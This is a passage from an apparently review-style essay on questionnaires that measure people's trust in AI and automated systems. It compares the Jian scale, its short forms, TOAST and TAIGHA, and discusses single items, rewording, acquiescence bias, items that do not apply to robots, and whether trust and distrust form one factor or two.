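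In October 2023, McGrath and colleagues tested the short scale using the phone-plan stories in two studies, one on performance with 182 people and one on integrity with 180. About half the participants in each study answered the short scale, and the rest answered the full one. The effect of a good versus a bad performance story was 2.1 on the short scale and 1.6 on the full one. For integrity, the effects were 1.9 and 1.8.

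The short scale also predicted intentions about as well as the full scale. In a regression, a predictor's standardised weight is how many standard deviations the outcome changes when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay the same. For performance, the weight was 0.75 with the short scale and 0.83 with the full scale. For integrity, it was 0.92 with the short scale and 0.66 with the full scale.

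This is good evidence that an experimenter who used the short scale would reach much the same conclusions about groups. It doesn't show that both scales would rank individuals in the same order, because each person answered only one of them. McGrath and colleagues also chose the items partly for their correlation with intentions, which partly explains why those items predict intentions. Testing new participants rules out the possibility that the items had correlated with intentions only by chance, but this way of choosing items still favours statements close in meaning to "I would follow the system's recommendation".

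The short scale had an alpha of 0.97 in both studies, above the recommended maximum of 0.90 that *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* mentions. For a scale with three items, that alpha implies an average correlation between items of about 0.92, so the items nearly repeat one another.

Some of this agreement comes from the design of the studies. A good or bad story moves all three answers in the same direction, and in the performance study the difference between the stories accounts for about half of the variance in short-scale scores. If McGrath and colleagues calculated a single alpha for all readers, alpha among people who read the same story would be nearer 0.94, with an average correlation of about 0.84. Even then, the second and third questions would add little to the first. This isn't necessarily a fault in a scale meant for quick, repeated use, and McGrath and colleagues plan to report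 on a single-item measure next.

The short scale has no items about deception, underhanded behaviour or integrity, because those did less well in the comparison. Yet average scores on it rose from 2.92 for the dishonest assistant to 5.30 for the honest one, which is more puzzling. McGrath and colleagues consider this a strength. On their reading, people trust a system less when they learn that it has misled them, and three general questions are enough to detect the change.

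The result has at least two other possible explanations. The dishonest assistant also gave worse advice, which cost the user money, so readers had reason to call it unreliable whatever they thought of its honesty. Or readers may have been judging the assistant as good or bad overall, in which case almost any favourable statement about it would have produced a similar difference. Researchers could test the first explanation with a story in which the sponsored plan is the best one available. If trust still fell, bad advice could not be the reason. They could test the second by asking about something irrelevant, such as the look of the app. If the dishonest assistant's app also got worse ratings for its looks, an overall judgement would be the more likely explanation.

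### Trust in people and trust in AI

Before reading their story, participants in all four studies rated how much they generally trust other people and how much they generally trust machines. McGrath and colleagues expected both ratings to correlate positively with scores on the Jian scale, and they treated this as a test of the scale's validity.

The tendency to trust machines partly passed the test. It correlated with trust in the system at between 0.41 and 0.73 among readers of the good stories, but the correlations were mostly weaker among readers of the bad stories, and several were close to zero. McGrath and colleagues suggest that people's reactions to a failing system may depend more on whether they had expected machines to be nearly perfect.

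The tendency to trust other people mostly failed to predict trust in the AI system. The four studies give ten correlations between the two, each from a group of about 90 people, and only one is statistically significant. Eight are positive, and their average is about 0.1, so there may be a weak relationship that these groups are too small to detect. It would account for only about 1% of the variance in trust in the system.

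Montag, Klugah-Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated*, studied 90 people and found no link between trust in people, as measured by a personality questionnaire, and ratings of trust in AI products. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* reports more mixed results from China, where a general tendency to trust helped explain trust in people and in AI with a physical form, but not trust in AI without one.

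The failed prediction means either that the Jian scale misses part of trust or that the theory that trusting people also trust machines is wrong. The second seems more likely, since the study by Montag and colleagues used different questions and found much the same thing. The result matters less for the scale than for applying research on trust between people to machines. Jian and colleagues inferred from their word ratings that such research might apply, but people who trust others easily do not seem much more likely to trust AI, so findings about who trusts other people may not carry over.

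### Questionnaires for particular purposes

Some researchers have built new scales instead of testing old ones. Wojton, Porter and colleagues published the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) in 2020. It has nine items, four about understanding ("I understand the system's limitations") and five about performance ("The system performs consistently"). They found that the items formed these two factors in military-affiliated and civilian samples, and that scores on the two factors predicted scores on related constructs.

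None of the nine items contains the word "trust", and the ones about understanding seem to measure something else. A doctor who knows that a system is useless for skin diseases understands its limitations well, which will raise her score. Understanding may help people calibrate their trust, but that does not make it part of trust.

The evidence for TOAST is stronger than that from McGrath and colleagues in one respect, because it includes a test on people who used a system. Porter and Fealing asked 294 people to sort pictures of bullets and empty casings, with small bonuses for doing well. Participants worked by themselves or with an automated helper that was right 90% or 60% of the time. After up to 60 decisions, TOAST scores had fallen among those with the less accurate helper and stayed level among those with the more accurate one, as they should if the scale is valid.

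In the next phase, participants had to choose for four pictures at a time, with penalties of up to 100 points for a mistake. Scores then fell by similar amounts in both groups, although the good helper was no less accurate than before. Final scores had almost no correlation with reliance (−0.03). However, Porter and Fealing measured reliance by how strongly a person's choices responded to the size of the penalty, not by how often the person used the helper. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether people with higher scores relied on the helper more.

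Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, wanted a scale that also covers emotional trust, which they expected to matter more as people talk to chatbots. On their semantic differential scale, people place an agent between two opposite adjectives, so they can't simply agree with every statement. Of the 27 adjective pairs, 18 measure cognitive trust (such as "unreliable" to "reliable") and 9 measure affective trust (such as "apathetic" to "empathetic").

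The researchers developed the scale with 151 people who read about human and AI agents, and its two parts had alphas of 0.98 and 0.96. They then tested it on 44 people who read two chatbots' replies to a lonely user, and on 168 people who read conversations about Wi-Fi trouble and personal conflicts. The scores changed as expected when the researchers made the agent seem more capable or more caring. In the last study, the affective score helped predict answers to a single question about overall trust, while another scale's items on moral trust did not.

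This is evidence that the two parts differ, but it shows only that some ratings predict others. The adjectives also describe the agent, not the user's attitude to depending on it, so the scale may measure perceived trustworthiness rather than trust. A person can find a chatbot empathetic without being willing to act on its advice.

Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, tried to avoid this problem by asking about one piece of advice. Their items include "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice" and "I feel tense about taking the AI's advice into account". A language model wrote 60 candidate items, an automated procedure cut them to 28, and the researchers kept 10 after consulting ten experts. They then gave 385 British adults a description of a patient's symptoms. Participants chose between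 emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, read an AI system's advice, and chose again.

The five TAIGHA trust items had an alpha of 0.94 and correlated at 0.67 with the Jian scale. Their correlations with measures that should be unrelated to trust, such as mental effort and confidence in one's own abilities, were all below 0.2. Kopka and colleagues also compared the ratings with behaviour. Among the 146 people whose first choice differed from the AI's advice, switching to its recommendation correlated at 0.35 with the TAIGHA trust score and at 0.24 with the Jian scale.

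Kopka and colleagues conclude that TAIGHA, a scale designed for health advice, explains behaviour better than the more general Jian scale. The difference is suggestive, but a standard test for comparing two correlations from the same people gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They attribute the difference to the Jian scale being based on the model by Mayer and colleagues, which emphasises trustworthiness. But Jian and colleagues based their scale on students' word ratings, not on that model. A simpler explanation is that several TAIGHA items ask about following or relying on the advice, the behaviour they are supposed to predict. Participants also answered these items after making their final choice, so some of those who had switched may have reported more trust to justify switching.

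## The case that trust ratings mislead

McGrath and colleagues tested complete questionnaires and controlled the wording. Many other researchers take less care. Critics complain that they ask too few questions, change the ones they borrow, collect answers that are too favourable, and ask about qualities a machine may not be able to have. Some of these faults only make the scores less precise, while others change what the scores mean.

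### One question instead of several

Most of the home-made measures that Kohn and colleagues found to be so common have a single item, which asks in one form or another how much the person trusts the system. Researchers also cut published scales down to one item. A 1992 scale by Lee and Moray has four, on predictability, dependability, faith and trust, but many of its users ask only about trust. (McGrath and colleagues cite the review as listing 30 separate scales, but the 30 measures include behavioural and physiological ones. Only 16 are kinds of self-report.)

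The best-known research on AI looks somewhat better, but even studies with standardised questionnaires are hard to compare because researchers choose so many different ones. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) covers the 128 most cited articles on the subject. Researchers used standardised questionnaires in 74 of them and wrote their own items in 35. The Jian scale was the most popular, with 17 studies, and the rest drew on 51 other sources, most of which were used in only one or two studies.

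A researcher cannot calculate alpha for a single item, because alpha depends on the correlations between items. The formula still shows how much reliability is lost by asking only one question. If the items of a trust scale correlate at 0.5 on average, one item has a reliability of 0.5, three items have (3 × 0.5) / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75, and twelve have (12 × 0.5) / (1 + 11 × 0.5) = 0.92.

Suppose also that answers to each item have a standard deviation of 1.4 points on the seven-point scale. Half of the variance in each item is random error, so the typical error in one doctor's answer is about one point. Averaging over k items divides this error by the square root of k.

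| Number of items | Reliability | Typical error in one person's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 point |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 points |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.3 points |

A doctor who circles 5 on a single question could easily have an underlying attitude of 4 or 6. This is a serious problem for a hospital that wants to know which of its doctors trust a system too much.

Random error matters less to an experimenter who compares groups, because it also averages out across people. Suppose a new explanation raises doctors' trust by half a standard deviation. Random error widens the spread of scores, so the effect will look smaller, at about 0.35 standard deviations with one item and 0.48 with twelve. An experimenter who asks one question therefore needs about 85% more participants than one who asks twelve to have the same chance of detecting the effect. In an online study, recruiting them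 may be worthwhile to keep the questionnaire short.

People may understand a question about trust differently, and adding participants doesn't fix this. One doctor may take "trust" to mean that the system is accurate, another that she would act on its advice, and a third that its maker is honest. If the questionnaire has only one statement, a researcher can't tell which meaning a doctor had in mind when she answered 5. Using several statements at least lets the researcher check whether answers about accuracy and honesty correlate.

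The main argument for single items is that they interrupt people less. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an experiment in which 75 people did 40 trials of a memory test. In each trial they picked out the image they had seen before, received an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice, and then marked their trust on a line. With the 12-item Jian scale, each person would have had to give 480 ratings instead of 40. The frequent ratings let the researchers study how trust changed from trial to trial, and they found, for example, that outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, affected how people adjusted their trust.

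Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) found the same defence in their survey of 96 papers, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*. Researchers who used improvised single items often justified them as less intrusive, and some made up for the lower reliability by also measuring behaviour or physiological responses. But this defence works only when researchers ask about trust repeatedly. In 88 of the 128 articles reviewed in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, researchers measured trust just once. Researchers who ask only at the end of an experiment usually have a minute for a few more questions.

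Researchers can also estimate a single item's reliability by asking it again. The correlation between two ratings will be too low if people's trust has really changed in the meantime, but a third rating helps to separate change from error:

reliability = (r12 × r23) / r13

where r12 is the correlation between the first and second ratings, and so on. Suppose that the item's reliability is 0.5 and that people's underlying trust correlates at 0.8 from one rating to the next. Neighbouring ratings will correlate at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the first and third at 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. A simple retest would put the reliability at 0.4, while the formula gives (0.4 × 0.4) / 0.32 = 0.5, the right answer. It assumes that the errors are independent and equally large each time, and that earlier trust affects later trust only through the trust in between. A doctor who misreads the question in the same way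 three times will still look perfectly reliable.

Single items may also be better than the example suggests. Kohn and colleagues cite research in which one item from a longer scale often predicted outcomes as well as the whole scale, if the scale measured a single dimension. Similarly, the second and third items in McGrath and colleagues' short form add little to the first.

A direct question may even be more valid than a long scale. When Kohn and colleagues used Mayer and colleagues' model to sort the 16 kinds of self-report, seven, including the Jian scale, covered both trust and perceived trustworthiness. The question "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?", from Lee and Moray's 1994 research, covered only trust. Kohn and colleagues don't reject single items, but they recommend taking them from larger scales and citing the source. Their advice seems right for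 experiments that follow trust over time. It doesn't settle what people mean by "trust", but a researcher could reduce that problem by defining the word first.

### Changing the wording

Even researchers who borrow a tested questionnaire often have to edit it. In 1999, Mayer and Davis asked employees whether they wished they had a good way "to keep an eye on top management". Lyons and Guznov later reworded this as a wish to monitor the route decisions of "the system". In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (2021), Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues changed it again, to the decisions of "the robot".

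Each rewording is reasonable, but the statement may no longer measure the same thing. An employee who wants to keep an eye on her managers probably suspects their motives, but a doctor who trusts an AI system may still want to monitor its decisions because she considers that part of her job.

The Jian scale has gone through similar changes. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues note that researchers who study robots replace "the system" with "the robot", and that some offer five answers instead of seven. An average of 4 out of 5 is three quarters of the way up the scale, which corresponds to 5.5 out of 7. This conversion assumes that people spread their answers over five options in the same proportions as over seven.

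People also alter statements by accident. *Towards a Conversational Measure of Trust* (Li, Alsaid and colleagues, 2020) quotes one of the Jian scale's items as "the system is suspicious." The actual item, "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output", describes the user's attitude, not the system.

Reviewers have begun to track such changes. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers the Jian scale, warns that researchers can easily undermine a validated questionnaire by altering its components. Akyurt's *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction* (2026) examined 63 studies published between 2023 and 2026 and recorded whether researchers had kept all of a scale's items and whether they had adapted any.

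Some studies do not alter the Jian scale. Robert Gutzwiller and his colleagues found at least 100 reports that used it unchanged. Alterations also do not always do harm. McGrath and colleagues wrote "the AI assistant" in their short form, and its scores still differed greatly between good and bad systems. But people might have given different scores if the form had said "the system".

Wischnewski and colleagues chose the word "automation" for their survey but acknowledged that the term a researcher uses affects what readers expect of a system. If so, two studies could report different levels of trust in the same software because one called it "AI" and the other "a computer program".

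A related worry is that human-like descriptions make people trust a system more. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this with 954 people and 16 imaginary products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two legal advisers. They wrote a human-like description and a plain one for each product. In the human-like one, the product might know or decide things, choose on its own, have neurons, or tell users things. The plain one avoided such language. Participants saw one randomly assigned product of each pair described in human-like terms and the other in plain terms, then chose between them.

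When asked which system they would be more likely to trust, participants chose the product with the human-like description 2,544 times and the other 2,441 times. That is 51.0%, with a margin of error of roughly 1.4 percentage points, so the average effect of human-like language was small or zero. When asked which system would give its users better output, they chose the product with the human-like description 50.9% of the time.

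The average hides some differences between products. In the first of two studies, 57% of participants preferred the recommender system with the human-like description, but only 43% preferred the drone with one. The second study paired the products with different kinds of human-like language, and the result for drones did not recur. Inie and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the product as well as the language. Some of the variation may be due to chance. Across eight pairs, two questions and two studies, they made 32 such comparisons. Five were statistically significant, when one or two would be expected by chance alone.

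These results are reassuring about human-like language but don't settle how far researchers can safely edit a questionnaire. Participants had to choose a product even if they distrusted both, and several said they had picked the lesser of two evils. Their choices therefore show which product they preferred, not how much they trusted either. Inie and colleagues also changed the description of the product rather than the wording of a trust statement, and did not test the label "AI" on its own.

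A researcher who needs to adapt a scale could test the change by giving half the participants the original wording and half the new one. If the two groups give similar scores, and the items correlate in the same way in both, the change probably has little effect on what the scale measures.

### Answers that are too favourable

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) tested whether the Jian scale itself biases people's answers in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* They concluded that the original version skews towards positive ratings, and they warn that this bias may have affected a large body of research because so many researchers have used that version.

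A high average alone would not show that the questionnaire is biased, since people may rate a system highly because it deserves it. Li and colleagues attribute the bias to the order of the items and the unequal numbers of favourable and unfavourable ones. The George Mason University database lists the Jian scale as having five unfavourable statements followed by seven favourable ones.

Having seven favourable statements and five unfavourable ones can explain only part of any skew in the total score. Suppose a doctor tends to agree with whatever she reads, which adds one point to each of her answers. Once the researcher reverses her answers to the unfavourable statements, she has gained seven points and lost five, so her average rises by 2/12, or about 0.17 points. Even someone who circles 7 for every statement averages (7 × 7 + 5 × 1) / 12 = 4.5, just half a point above the middle of the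 scale.

The problem is worse for questionnaires with only favourable statements, such as the three-item short form, where the same tendency to agree raises the doctor's average by a full point. Someone who always circles 7 on such a questionnaire gets the highest possible trust score. Unfavourable statements protect against this, but they can also produce false factors in a factor analysis.

The effect of the order is harder to predict. Starting with five statements about deception and harm might make people suspicious and lower their later ratings. Or people who have just denied that the system is deceptive might feel committed to praising it. An experimenter can avoid the question by showing each person the statements in a different random order.

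A tendency to agree with statements is a particular problem for research on trust, because it may be related to trust itself. Posten (2022), in *Who's a yea‐sayer?*, tested this link with large international surveys and new studies. In the survey data, people who habitually trust others tended to agree more with statements on many different subjects. They might therefore score higher on a questionnaire of favourably worded statements, such as "I am confident in the system", without trusting AI any more than others do.

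McGrath and colleagues' results from the Jian scale show little sign of this. Trust in other people predicted trust in AI poorly, perhaps because the scale's favourable and unfavourable statements were nearly balanced.

The best defence of the Jian scale against the charge of bias is that many studies only compare scores. If the scale adds half a point to everyone's rating, the difference between two groups stays the same. People also give low ratings on the scale when they have reason to, as readers of McGrath and colleagues' bad stories did. But a skewed scale may be less sensitive, because people who already give high ratings have less room to raise them. Kohn and colleagues cite research by Kristin Schaefer in which the Jian scale was less sensitive than other measures.

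The defence fails when the level of trust matters. Wischnewski and colleagues say that researchers most often test calibration by checking whether people rate a reliable system as more trustworthy than an unreliable one. They point out that people could pass this test while trusting both systems too much. To detect overtrust, a researcher has to know what level of trust a given score represents, and half a point of bias could then change the conclusion. Comparisons are also distorted when the bias differs between groups, for instance if one group contains more people who agree with every statement.

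Li and colleagues propose replacing leading statements with a conversation. An AI agent might start by inviting users to describe their experience in their own words, then ask what they think of the system's performance. These questions avoid suggesting that the system could be deceptive, and the agent can ask people to clarify what they mean, which no rating scale can do. However, the proposal covers only how to write the questions. Researchers would still have to turn the answers into scores and show that those scores measure trust.

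### Questions that do not fit the machine

People usually answer every question on a form, even one that makes no sense to them. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues let participants avoid rating such questions by adding two options to each item, "Non-applicable to robots in general" and "Non-applicable to this robot".

In the first study, 78 people watched a video that told a story in text, with a picture of the robot. In the story, a robot without human features guides the viewer to a meeting room, but on the way it enters the wrong room and spins in two circles. Later the fire alarm sounds, smoke fills the office, and the robot beckons the viewer to follow it away from a glowing exit sign.

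Each person then answered one of four sets of questions. The Reliance Intention Scale, which Lyons and Guznov adapted from Mayer and Davis, covers the person's own attitudes and plans. On Schaefer's scale, people estimate what percentage of the time the robot will do certain things, such as provide feedback. The other two sets are halves of Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle's Multidimensional Measure of Trust, one on whether the robot is capable and reliable and the other on whether it is sincere and ethical.

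On average, people marked 34% of the sincere and ethical items as not applicable to robots in general, compared with 7% of the capable and reliable items and none on the other two scales. Nearly half rejected "principled", and 9 of the 21 people who saw them rejected "truthful" and "benevolent". Other items applied to robots in general but not to this particular robot. For example, 8 of 21 people saw no sense in asking whether they could confide in it, since it didn't talk.

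The reasons people gave for their ratings are more worrying than the percentages. Some thought that honesty was a human quality, so they disagreed that the robot was honest or chose the neutral answer. Others reasoned that a robot can't lie, so it must be honest, and gave it a high rating. Both groups believed that robots have no human morals, but the questionnaire recorded low trust for the first and high trust for the second. Other people rated the programmer instead of the robot, or redefined "honest" to suit a machine.

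The second study, with 126 people, added a story about a talking, human-like robot. You and the robot compete in a computer game, and it promises not to use a power that would freeze your spaceship. It then uses the power, apologises, and explains that it pressed the wrong button. This time everyone answered all four sets of questions, but only about half were given the non-applicable options. The table adds the two options together.

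| Questions | Not applicable, evacuation robot | Not applicable, game robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance Intention Scale | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| Schaefer's scale | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Capable and reliable | 11.0% | 5.0% |
| Sincere and ethical | 31.9% | 5.7% |

Even the share of sincere and ethical items that people considered inapplicable to *robots in general* fell from 19% to 4%. A fixed opinion about robots should not depend on which robot a person has just read about. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues conclude that people's ideas of robots are fragile, and that people think of robots as more human-like in a social situation. The stories differ in the robot's appearance, speech and actions, so the study can't show which of these caused the change.

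The average trust scores hardly changed when people had to answer every question. For the evacuation robot, the sincere and ethical score was 4.03 with or without the non-applicable options. For the game robot, it was 3.20 with them and 3.43 without. This is the best evidence that ill-fitting questions do little harm, and Chita-Tegmark and colleagues regard the overall scores as robust. But the groups had only about 30 people each, so the study could have missed a half-point difference for the game robot.

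A stable average can also hide answers that mean different things. If one person gives the robot a 7 for honesty, thinking machines can't lie, and another gives it a 1, thinking machines can't be honest, their average is 4. Two people moderately confident in its honesty might also average 4. An experimenter who looks only at group averages won't notice the difference, but the individual scores will be poor guides to who trusts the robot.

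People chose "Neither disagree nor agree" more often for items that others had marked as not applicable. On Schaefer's scale, which has no neutral answer, they more often chose 0% for such items. So a neutral 4 may mean moderate trust or that the person couldn't answer, and a 0% may mean that the question made no sense rather than that the robot always fails. Researchers average these answers with the others as if they all expressed degrees of trust.

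Chita-Tegmark and colleagues advise against deleting the moral items. Most people who read about the game robot had no trouble rating its sincerity, which is a sensible thing to ask about after a broken promise. Conversational AI systems may resemble that robot more than the silent one, in which case the moral items would suit a chatbot better than a program that marks suspicious areas on a scan. The Jian scale was not among the four sets of questions, but Hoffman and colleagues objected to its statement about integrity on similar grounds.

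They recommend keeping the items and letting people mark them as not applicable to this robot, not applicable to any robot, or impossible to judge without more information. Researchers should then report how often people did so. The drawback is that two people's averages may come from different items. A doctor who skips every question about honesty gets a score for competence alone, while a colleague who answers them all gets a score that combines competence and honesty. Reporting the two scores separately would show that difference.

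## Whether trust and distrust are one scale or two

Some researchers reverse the answers to the Jian scale's five unfavourable statements and average all 12 answers into one trust score. Others report two scores, averaging the answers to the seven favourable statements for trust and to the five unfavourable ones for distrust.

The choice matters when a person's answers to one group of statements are not the reverse of their answers to the other. If a doctor circles 6 for every statement, reversing turns her answers to the five unfavourable statements into 2s, and her overall score is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12 = 4.33. A colleague who circles 4 every time scores 4.00, and one who circles 2 every time scores 3.67. The three scores are close, although the first doctor seems to have strong feelings both for and against the system and the third seems to have hardly any.

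In 1998, Roy Lewicki, Daniel McAllister and Robert Bies argued that trust and distrust are separate, so that a person can be high or low on each. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) applies this two-by-two framework to chatbots. The table pairs its examples with answers such users might give on the Jian scale, and with the resulting total.

| Chatbot user | Trust items | Distrust items | Total score |
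|---|---|---|---|
| Has seen it write good poems and disregards its weaknesses | 6 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Has found its scientific references inaccurate and double-checks its answers | 2 | 6 | 2.00 |
| Uses it for poems but always checks its references | 6 | 6 | 4.33 |
| Has never used a chatbot and has no basis for a judgement | 2 | 2 | 3.67 |

The experienced user who both trusts and distrusts the chatbot gets nearly the same total score as the newcomer. But someone who circles 6 for every item may have mixed feelings or may just tend to agree with whatever she reads. Researchers reverse the unfavourable items partly to cancel out that tendency.

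### Opposite words

Jian and colleagues recommended a single scale because the average ratings of words for trust and for distrust correlated at −0.95 and −0.96. They calculated that any further factor could explain at most 10% of the variance in trust ratings, since 1 − 0.95² is about 0.10.

Each data point in these correlations is a word, not a person. Words close in meaning to "trust", such as "loyalty", were far in meaning from "distrust". This can't tell us whether people who trust a machine also distrust it, because no student rated both trust and distrust, and none rated a particular machine. Qualities with opposite names can occur together, as when a job applicant has many strengths and many weaknesses.

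Scharowski and colleagues contrast these figures with the correlation of −0.70 they found between people's trust and distrust scores. The two results are compatible, because two words can be almost perfect antonyms even if people's attitudes don't fall on a single scale.

### Arguments for and against two attitudes

Supporters of two dimensions often argue that trust and distrust involve different emotions. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann described trust as calm and distrust as more intensely emotional. Lewicki and colleagues connected trust with hope, faith and confidence, and distrust with fear, scepticism and cynicism. Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in *Distrust in (X)AI*, also cite imaging research that associated trust with brain areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust with brain areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss.

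These differences are compatible with a single dimension. Financial gains and losses, for example, lie on one scale even though people may enjoy winning money and dread losing it.

Luhmann's other argument, which seems stronger, is that trust and distrust both help people cope with uncertainty, but in different ways. Trust lets a person take a risk by putting bad outcomes out of mind, while distrust leads her to focus on those outcomes and protect herself. A doctor with neither attitude might ignore an AI system, whereas a doctor who distrusts it might check its every diagnosis or ask the hospital to remove it. If so, a distrust score would contain information that a low trust score does not.

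In 2007, David Schoorman, Roger Mayer and James Davis rejected the distinction between trust and distrust. They were answering a claim that most theorists now regarded the two as separate constructs and as opposites. If they are opposites, they replied, "there is little added value to treating them as separate constructs". They also objected that researchers who claimed to study distrust had merely reversed their measures of trust.

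Examples of people who trust and distrust at once are less convincing if the trust and the distrust are about different things, as they may be in the following cases. Scharowski and Perrig suggest that a user might trust ChatGPT to write an email but distrust it to write code or play chess. They also mention Roosevelt and Stalin, who are said to have trusted and distrusted each other during the Second World War. Roosevelt might have counted on Stalin to fight Germany while doubting his plans for after the war.

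A user may trust a chatbot for poems but not for references. Lee and See define trust in terms of a person's goals in a particular situation, so she may have a separate attitude towards depending on the chatbot for each task. Each attitude could lie on a single line from distrust to trust. Her high scores for both trust and distrust look contradictory because the Jian scale's items are about "the system" as a whole. The scores don't show which task she distrusts, so a researcher would learn more by asking about each task separately.

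Schepman and Rodway (2026), in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, think it is important that a questionnaire captures the public's ambivalence about AI. AI in general covers even more than a chatbot does, so some of this ambivalence may also come from people thinking of several applications at once.

A better example would involve one task. Scharowski and Perrig mention smokers trying to quit, who may have positive and negative feelings about the same cigarettes. A doctor might likewise feel confident in a system's blood clot diagnoses because they are usually right, and afraid of them because the rare mistakes are impossible to spot. If many people feel this way about a single task, one score will misrepresent them.

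### What the factor analyses found

Spain, Bustamente and Bliss tested the Jian scale with automation in *Towards an empirically developed scale for system trust* (2008) and found that trust and distrust formed separate factors. In 2023, Sebastian Perrig and colleagues found the same with an AI system that estimated property values, although they had to remove two items before the two-factor model fitted acceptably. All their participants saw a system that worked well, so the study could not show how people rate a bad one on the scale.

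Scharowski and colleagues filled this gap with a much larger experiment, analysing answers from 1,485 Americans. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, one of which performed well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one gave wrong answers, such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, people filled in the Jian scale with "the AI" in place of "the system", for a total of 2,970 sets of answers.

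The researchers then compared a one-factor model with a model that has separate factors for trust and distrust. Each model predicts how strongly the items correlate, and three common measures describe how well those predictions fit the data. RMSEA measures the misfit, adjusted for the model's complexity. SRMR is the typical gap between the predicted and actual correlations. CFI compares the model with one in which no items are related, and a perfect fit is 1.

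| Measure of fit | Researchers' target | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The one-factor model misses all three targets. The two-factor model meets two of them, but its RMSEA of 0.103 is well above the researchers' limit. The results are good evidence that two factors describe the answers better than one, but weaker evidence that they do so well.

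Adding factors also makes a better fit easier to achieve. The one-factor model is a two-factor model whose factors correlate perfectly, so adding the second factor can't increase the raw misfit. PytlikZillig, Hamm and colleagues (2016), in *The dimensionality of trust-relevant constructs in four institutional domains*, also found that the best-fitting models of trust in institutions kept every construct separate. But the improvement in Scharowski and colleagues' study is much too large to be chance.

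In the one-factor model, the statement about reliability had a loading of 0.96, but the one about underhanded behaviour had a loading of only 0.48. Giving the unfavourable statements their own factor raised the loading for underhanded behaviour to 0.68 and hardly changed the loadings for the favourable statements. The loading for "I am familiar with the AI" stayed at 0.49, which is further evidence that this statement fits poorly with the rest of the scale.

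Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70. The seven trust items had an alpha of 0.94 and the five distrust items 0.88. If both groups measured the same attitude in opposite directions, random error alone would weaken a perfect correlation to −√(0.94 × 0.88), or about −0.91. The observed correlation is strong, but clearly weaker than that.

Much of the −0.70 correlation between trust and distrust comes from differences between the videos. A video of a bad system lowers almost everyone's trust and raises almost everyone's distrust. When these differences are removed using the published averages and standard deviations, the correlation among people who watched the same video is only about −0.46. This looks like better evidence for two attitudes than the −0.70 does. However, trust in the bad systems averaged about 2 on a scale that starts at 1, so many people had little room to give lower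 ratings, which may have weakened the correlation.

The videos changed trust and distrust by nearly equal amounts, in opposite directions. Compared with the good chatbot, the bad one scored 2.57 points lower on trust and 2.50 points higher on distrust. For the car, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05 points. If trust and distrust are independent attitudes, some event should change one more than the other, and neither mistake did.

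Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, combined data from four experiments in which a total of 129 students actually used a system, an imperfect alarm that helped them with flight-simulator tasks. Trust and distrust again formed separate factors. Only the trust factor predicted scores on another questionnaire, which covers the performance, process and purpose of automation as Lee and See described them.

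Yamani and colleagues conclude that the Jian scale is a poor choice for researchers who base their work on Lee and See's theory. The sample is small for such a complicated analysis, but the results suggest that the two-factor pattern is not limited to people watching videos. The students all used the same kind of alarm, so their scores lacked the large differences between good and bad systems that strengthened the correlation in Scharowski and colleagues' data.

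### Whether the wording creates the second factor

All the trust items in the Jian scale are favourable and all the distrust items are unfavourable. A factor analysis could therefore separate them because people react differently to the two kinds of wording, even if they have only one attitude. Scharowski and Perrig take this possibility seriously and describe several ways it could happen:

- Careless people may settle into a pattern of answers and overlook that a statement is unfavourable.
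- Careful people may not see two words as opposites in the way the researchers intended.
- People with no strong opinion may choose answers near the middle, or agree slightly with both kinds of statement.

They cite research by Neal Schmitt and a colleague in which careless answers from 10% of respondents were enough to distort the factors. A rough calculation shows how so few people can have this effect. Suppose everyone has a single attitude, random error limits the correlation between the two scores to −0.91, and a share p of people answer the unfavourable statements as if they were favourable. Their scores correlate positively instead of negatively, so the overall correlation becomes about −0.91 × (1 − 2p), which reaches −0.70 when p is about 0.12.

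This much carelessness seems unlikely in Scharowski and colleagues' study. They used attention checks and excluded only 15 of the 1,500 people they recruited. The Jian scale also begins with its unfavourable statements, so people could not have got used to favourable ones first. And a word like "deceptive" is harder to miss than a "not" in the middle of a sentence.

A tendency to give high ratings is harder to rule out. Scharowski and colleagues found that positive emotions correlated at 0.41 with trust and −0.17 with distrust, while negative emotions correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If distrust were simply the reverse of trust, the two correlations for each kind of emotion should be about equal in size. The researchers had predicted that trust would be more closely related to positive emotions and distrust to negative ones, and they take the result as support for two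 separate constructs.

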